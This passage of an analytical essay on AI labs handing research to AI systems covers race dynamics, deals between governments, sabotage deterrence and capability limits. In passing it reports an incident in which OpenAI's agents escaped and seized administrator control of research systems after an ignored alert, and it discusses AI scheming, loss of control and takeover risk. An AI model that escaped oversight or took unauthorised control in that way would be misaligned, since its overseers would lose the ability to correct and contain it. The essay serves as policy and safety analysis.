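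A better measure would follow Kokotajlo's comparison with the child king and the vizier. Before each major decision, the lab could record what its AIs recommend and what its leaders would do before seeing that advice, then compare both with the final choice. If the leaders nearly always moved towards the AIs' answer when the two differed, the lab would have handed over more of its strategy than its word counts suggest. It should also track how the choices turned out, since people may follow advice simply because it is good.

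### Why the labs delegate

OpenAI and Anthropic give several reasons for delegating AI development to AI, and the main one is not that humans would be too slow in an emergency. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that doing so "is speeding up our work", a reason any business might give. OpenAI mentions cheaper AI for the public, and help with alignment and defences against dangerous agents.

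Pachocki is more direct about competition, writing that OpenAI focuses its research on AIs that improve AI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Pachocki adds that greatly speeding up AI research may not be the right thing for the field to do together. A company can think that everyone should go slower and still expect to lose its influence if it alone slows down.

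That reasoning leads to research automation well before any emergency. It also weakens the lab's later claim that it has run out of time, since the lab will have helped set the pace. OpenAI says its reasons for building automated researchers don't show that rapid self-improvement is desirable. But they are reasons to build systems that could improve themselves rapidly, and once those systems exist, a rival close behind would be a strong reason to use them.

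### When a rival's conduct changes the rules

Both companies have written safety policies that take careless rivals into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It first has to confirm that the danger has changed, announce that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its protections must also stay stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework to cover more of the training process.

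The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high the risk was and press the US government to regulate.

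Such clauses have some merit. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, withholding a similar model prevents less harm. The lab also loses customers, and perhaps influence, for little benefit.

But every lab can reason this way. Suppose each of five labs would add two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe by lowering its safeguards. Each can say that its two points are small compared with the danger the others already pose, but together they add about ten. The labs may all lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful developer near the frontier. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's limits how far it can lower them, but not by much if the rival has almost none.

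These clauses cover safeguards and don't tell a company to let AIs make its decisions. But oversight is a safeguard, so a lab could use the same reasoning to remove it. A lab that argues from lack of time is also lowering the standard for its own AIs because of what somebody else is doing.

By mid-2026 Anthropic was saying that it would slow down or pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since one company stopping alone would just change who was in the lead. This argument is plausible for a long pause but less convincing for a short one, as OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer and was still a leading lab in the autumn. A short pause can also be useful even if rivals don't join it, if the company uses the time to repair its own safeguards.

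### Dissent and defence

Some of the labs' staff think the companies are taking far too much risk. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving to avoid contributing to its race with OpenAI. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly", and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon while staying at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on course to solve the problem.

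If Hubinger, the head of alignment science, doesn't know how to align a superintelligence, a lab that handed decisions to its AIs would have to rely on them to work it out, as Greenblatt and Stastny propose. An estimate of more than 10% for everything that might go wrong also can't settle whether a lab should hand over decisions, because it doesn't separate the risk of doing so from the risk of keeping control.

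The companies defend themselves partly by saying that they are doing more than the law requires. OpenAI points to its pause, its stricter monitoring and its work on a formal policy for reporting incidents. It published a detailed account of the July escape, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the alignment problems behind it. Anthropic let METR see a great deal of internal data, though the public saw much less of it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

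Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, is sceptical of this kind of talk. He says technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Such audits would help show whether a company's claims about rivals and deadlines were true, so opposing them makes it harder to take the company's word that it has no time. A company that sincerely wants rules for everyone might still oppose a particular bill.

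### Too early, too late, or by drift

Kokotajlo forecast that most powerful actors would hand over trust too early and decisions too late. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he imagines an awkward period when AIs effectively control their own datacentres and have permission to improve themselves, while people still insist on approving things the AIs could do better.

The events of 2026 fit the first half fairly well. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of its research systems before anyone at the company knew. The staff had not meant to trust them that far, but had assumed the test environment would contain the agents and had left their best monitors off. A company can misjudge how much it relies on its AIs, and so be further into a trust handoff than it thinks.

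There is less evidence for the second half. Human review slows Anthropic's programmers, but a slower release is not obviously harmful. The human mistake that caused harm in July was letting the agents continue after the June alert. If there was any decision that people were too slow to hand over that summer, it was the decision to stop the agents.

Greenblatt and Larsen expected companies to drift into a handoff as people became too slow to follow the work. The following changes in the labs' research fit this description quite well, and none resembled the more dramatic vote on Agent-4. Claude's share of the lead role at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. At OpenAI, agents overtook people in hours worked sometime in June. Anthropic may have passed its own early-warning threshold before it said so.

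A gradual handoff to AI is hard to challenge because nobody has to justify it. A committee that votes to hand over has to say how dangerous the rival is and why it trusts its AIs, and others can check those claims. A company that lets its AIs lead a little more of the work each month never has to do this. It could hand over all its research for convenience, and then find in an emergency that it no longer has the staff to take the work back.

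To prevent this, a company could decide in advance which figures would make it stop and review the arrangement, such as the AIs' share of research or the number of changes that no person has read. OpenAI already publishes some of the figures it would need. It has also set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which it says would work under human supervision. The announcement doesn't include a test that the system would have to pass before people supervised it less.

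## Proposals that would remove the deadline

OpenAI says it automates its own research to stay at the frontier, and Anthropic says it would pause only if the other leading labs did the same. Each company treats its rivals' speed as something it must accept, although its own speed is one reason those rivals hurry.

Suppose two labs both want to spend twelve months testing their AIs before handing research over to them. The first hears that the second may be ready in eleven months, so it cuts its testing to ten. The second finds out and cuts to eight. After a few more rounds, neither has time to test anything. Each lab can then truthfully say that it faces a deadline and that the danger comes from outside, even though the two labs created both deadlines themselves.

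People might be able to move a deadline of this kind, which would change how much risk a lab should accept from its AIs. In the first example earlier, handing over made sense even with a 44% chance of scheming, because keeping control carried a 50% chance of catastrophe. If an agreement between the labs lowered the 50% to 15% and nothing else changed, the highest acceptable chance of scheming would drop to about 6%.

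### How a race uses up precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far teams would cut their precautions in a race to build a powerful AI. Their model has a few simple rules:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
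- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first, and no other team gets a turn.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

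Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *seε*/*µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

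s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
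| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing. At full enmity, a leader with a capability of 0.8 and a rival at 0.7 settles on a safety level of 0.1, so its AI causes a disaster nine times in ten. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are more careful, because a team that would have won anyway gains nothing by taking extra risk.

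The percentages depend on an invented scale and are a poor guide to real labs. The teams in the model also can't negotiate, and no government can stop them. But the model suggests why labs could be so strongly tempted to drop oversight. The smaller *µ* is, the more the race depends on skipping precautions and the less on skill. When *µ* is close to zero, no team takes any precautions. By the estimates given earlier, AIs would work 10 to 50 times as fast without oversight, which would make skill matter very little by comparison.

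Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, merging teams, and steering research towards methods where recklessness gains little.

### Whether winning would help

In the race model, a team that wins safely gets what it wanted. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that this would be true of a country. They grant the two beliefs that usually lead people to favour an American race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous.

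If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. Stealing the research would let China keep up and erase America's lead, but if China can't steal it, an attack looks more attractive.

An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its own country if it escaped control. Its abilities would have to grow very fast to get that far ahead of every other system, which would leave people the least time to work out how to control it. Even if they kept control of it, the few people in charge would have the means to seize power at home.

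Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would hold back if it trusted the other to, as in the stag hunt described earlier. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore be worth having even if they missed many violations.

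Katzke and Futerman set out the best reply themselves. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it thinks the two outcomes would be equally bad, it should go ahead. Both countries might prefer that neither build one, but a government that can't get an agreement doesn't have that option. An agreement would have to cut the chance of China building one to less than 10% before waiting became safer, and people who favour racing think this too unlikely to plan on.

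The reply leaves out the risk of war. If the American project also had a 15% chance of provoking a war as bad as losing control, the total risk of racing would be about 24%, and waiting would be safer even without an agreement. Whether waiting is safer therefore depends largely on how likely a rival is to attack, which nobody knows how to measure.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that some people treat misalignment itself as a reason to race, since a careful country might prevent a careless one from building a rogue AI. The paper criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead. He seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

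### Where more time could come from

| Proposal | Who has to act | How it creates time |
|---|---|---|
| A verified deal | The American and Chinese governments | Both countries slow down together and check on each other |
| Threatened sabotage | Rival governments | A project that gets too close to superintelligence can expect an attack |
| Agreed limits on capability | The leading labs | Labs wait at each limit until their safeguards are good enough |
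| Letting rivals overtake | One lab | The lab stops racing, which may ease the pressure on the others |
| Brain emulation | A lab with enormous public support | Human minds run faster, so people get more done by the same date |

### Plan A: a verified deal

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends the first of these under the name Plan A. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles:

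1. *Buy time.* AI improves every year, but nobody sets off an intelligence explosion.
2. *Make all research transparent.* Companies publish how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters. Customers' conversations stay private.
3. *Spread AI widely.* Other companies and countries catch up, so no small group controls far better AI than everyone else.
4. *Keep the progress reversible.* If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centres built since it began.

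The fourth principle exists because the world's computing power keeps growing. Without this principle, if a deal broke down after some years, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and everything would happen faster than if there had been no deal.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how it could work between two governments that expect each other to cheat. They would first take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then look for the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. Sales records would help trace many of the rest. The chips they found would be moved to sites that both countries inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would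 need more than a decade to become dangerous. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but might be ready in one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first batch of equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

The two countries then let AI improve up to a ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause AI progress at the level of the best human experts, keep those AIs in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

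Plan A still includes a handoff. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. If a president tried to launch missiles during a coup, the AI would refuse. With no rival a few months behind, people would decide when to make the handoff based on the evidence about the AIs. Alexander adds that if the AIs then say they need until 2100 to build superintelligence safely, people should give them that time.

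The plan still leaves a deadline. Alexander thinks people have to finish the work within a decade or two, because hidden chips keep running, cheaper hardware will eventually let small groups train dangerous models, and treaties break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the planners have some sympathy for stopping completely, and the choice may depend on how long a deal with China would last.

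Ten years is still much better than three months. When asked why labs couldn't solve alignment within a few months, Kokotajlo replied, "Most things take more than three months." He doubts people could solve it without AI help even in a decade. But if they first had reliable AIs of about human level, he thinks those AIs might finish the work in a few years.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

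Critics have objected most to the second principle. Once a company publishes a new technique, anyone can use it to make a freely available model more dangerous, and nobody can take the knowledge back. Labs are also trying to protect their research from theft. In the race model, knowing more about rivals also makes a disaster more likely, but its teams have no agreement to verify. Under Plan A, each side needs this knowledge to check that the other is not cheating.

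Another criticism is that tracking chips would not help if a small lab discovered how to build superintelligence with little computing power. A third critic noticed that in the proposal's own list of ways it might fail, the monitoring usually works, but people explain the warning away, much as OpenAI's staff did with the alert in June 2026. Better instruments would do little to prevent this. More time might help, since people are more likely to dismiss a warning when acting on it would mean losing a race.

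Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One measure he lists would require labs to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones.

### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) don't believe countries would keep to a voluntary pause. Armed forces want abilities a pause would forbid, such as hacking, and without good inspections each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Hendrycks and his coauthors would instead rely on a threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

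A country close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it can control the AI, so they have good reason to stop it. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think no country could protect itself against all of this. Burying a giant data centre would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. If every government understands this, none gains by rushing, and superintelligence comes later even without a treaty.

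"Superintelligence Strategy" says that deterrence through the threat of sabotage would need maintenance. It recommends that governments make clear which actions would lead to which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a site that only serves customers. The threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to let inspectors in.

Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with an AI race, in which they fear that officials worried about losing to a rival would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of an AI. The lab in the earlier example would accept a 44% risk.

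One difficulty is knowing when to carry out the threat. Claude gradually came to lead more of Anthropic's research during 2026, and nothing happened that a foreign government would have recognised as the moment to attack. Progress from better software on the same chips is also hard to see from outside.

Labs have good reason to keep out spies and hackers, but doing so makes the problem worse, because a rival country can then no longer use the milder forms of sabotage and has only missiles left. The leading country may not believe that anyone would start a war over a training run, and may carry on. If it does believe the threat, it has a reason to hide its work and get through the last stage as quickly as possible, and it might well hand the research to its AIs to do so. The threat of sabotage also does nothing to stop a race between two labs in the same country.

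### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents the limits as a way to keep humanity in control while AI keeps improving. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

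If every leading lab kept to such limits, a lab that paused at one would not fall behind. The limits would also forbid the rushed handoff that Greenblatt and Stastny describe, because a lab would have to stop once it could no longer follow its AIs' work.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word fragment is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores.

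In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that labs must avoid letting AIs improve themselves without human oversight, but sees problems with basing a limit on perplexity. Labs measure perplexity after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. It therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs could also game it easily, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

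A limit could use several measures at once. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three: the share of its AI research that AIs do, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. If a lab stayed under a perplexity limit by moving its effort to reinforcement learning, the third measure might show the shift.

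As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until labs settle these questions, the proposal is open to the objection that Hendrycks and colleagues make to voluntary pauses.

Pachocki accepts that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Under the race model, publishing scores without agreeing on limits could make the race more dangerous, so the labs would do well to agree on them soon.

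The employees who appealed to the US government in July asked for help building the tools for a slowdown. They were asking for less than a slowdown, and a government could agree without deciding whether to trust China. If the tools existed before a crisis came, a lab would find it harder to claim that handing decisions to its AIs was the only choice.

### Whether China would slow down

The Treasury official quoted earlier said that the labs can't pause because China won't. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China getting ahead was America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

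There is a serious case for this position. The United States may never recover its lead if it slows down and China doesn't, but if it races needlessly, it can still slow down later as long as it has kept control. The equipment for checking compliance with a deal is at least a year away. A lead also gives a careful lab time for safety work, and giving it up could leave the most important decisions to somebody less careful. Even Plan A puts its own chances at one in five at most, so a government would be unwise to rely on it without a good alternative.

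China's intentions are harder to establish. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November Bessent announced a dialogue on superintelligence, in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither country committed to slowing down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

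These steps demand little, so a government that meant to race as hard as it could might still take them. But they don't show that China would refuse a deal either. In September it was Trump who said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Alexander argues that China, as the country behind, would gain from a deal that forced a tie. It might also sign and then try to catch up in secret, which is why the planners put so much work into inspections. A better test would be to offer China specific terms, including inspections of American sites, and see how it responds.

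Kokotajlo cites the Second World War as a precedent for cooperation, since American and Soviet officials planned operations together while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. The two countries had a common enemy that had already attacked them both. A rogue AI might one day become such an enemy, but in 2026 American officials still saw China as the main danger.

If each government tells its own people that the other will never pause, both have less reason to hold back. Bessent may be right about China, but a Chinese official could point to his remarks as evidence that America won't pause.

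### What one lab can do alone

A leading lab that can't reach any agreement could stop improving its models and let a rival overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap calls this *self-immolation*. The lab would put all its resources into safety research and preparing for a handoff, then give the results to whoever was going to carry out the handoff. Giving up its lead would also show governments and competitors that its warnings were sincere.

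Suppose the lab thinks its own handoff has a 35% chance of ending in catastrophe and its rival's has a 50% chance. On these invented numbers, stepping aside is better only if sharing its research, giving the warning and easing the race together bring the rival's risk below 35%. Greenblatt and Larsen think rivals might well fail to use the methods properly, but they add that a lab should be careful with this argument because it is so convenient for anyone who wants to stay ahead.

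They think a company is quite unlikely to step aside, because chief executives push hard to stay ahead. But they also think stepping aside may look obviously right in hindsight. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though the Nazis would have replaced anyone who refused. On this view, a lab can't excuse a reckless handoff by saying that a rival would have done the same.

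The roadmap's other alternative is to make people faster. *Whole brain emulation* would copy a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, so that human minds could think at the speed of AIs. People could then do the hard-to-check work themselves, without trusting an AI's judgement. This would weaken the claim that people are too slow to meet the deadline, though the deadline itself would stay the same.

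The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years once powerful AIs were available. It would need huge amounts of AI labour, perhaps trillions of dollars, and emergency government powers. The AIs doing the work would have to be free of scheming or under close control, so the lab would first have to solve part of the problem it was trying to avoid. Trust would also be a problem, since a person who could think many times faster than everyone else would be well placed to take power. Greenblatt and Larsen call the idea very hard with Plan B's one to three years and almost hopeless under Plan C, where the whole lead is a year at most.
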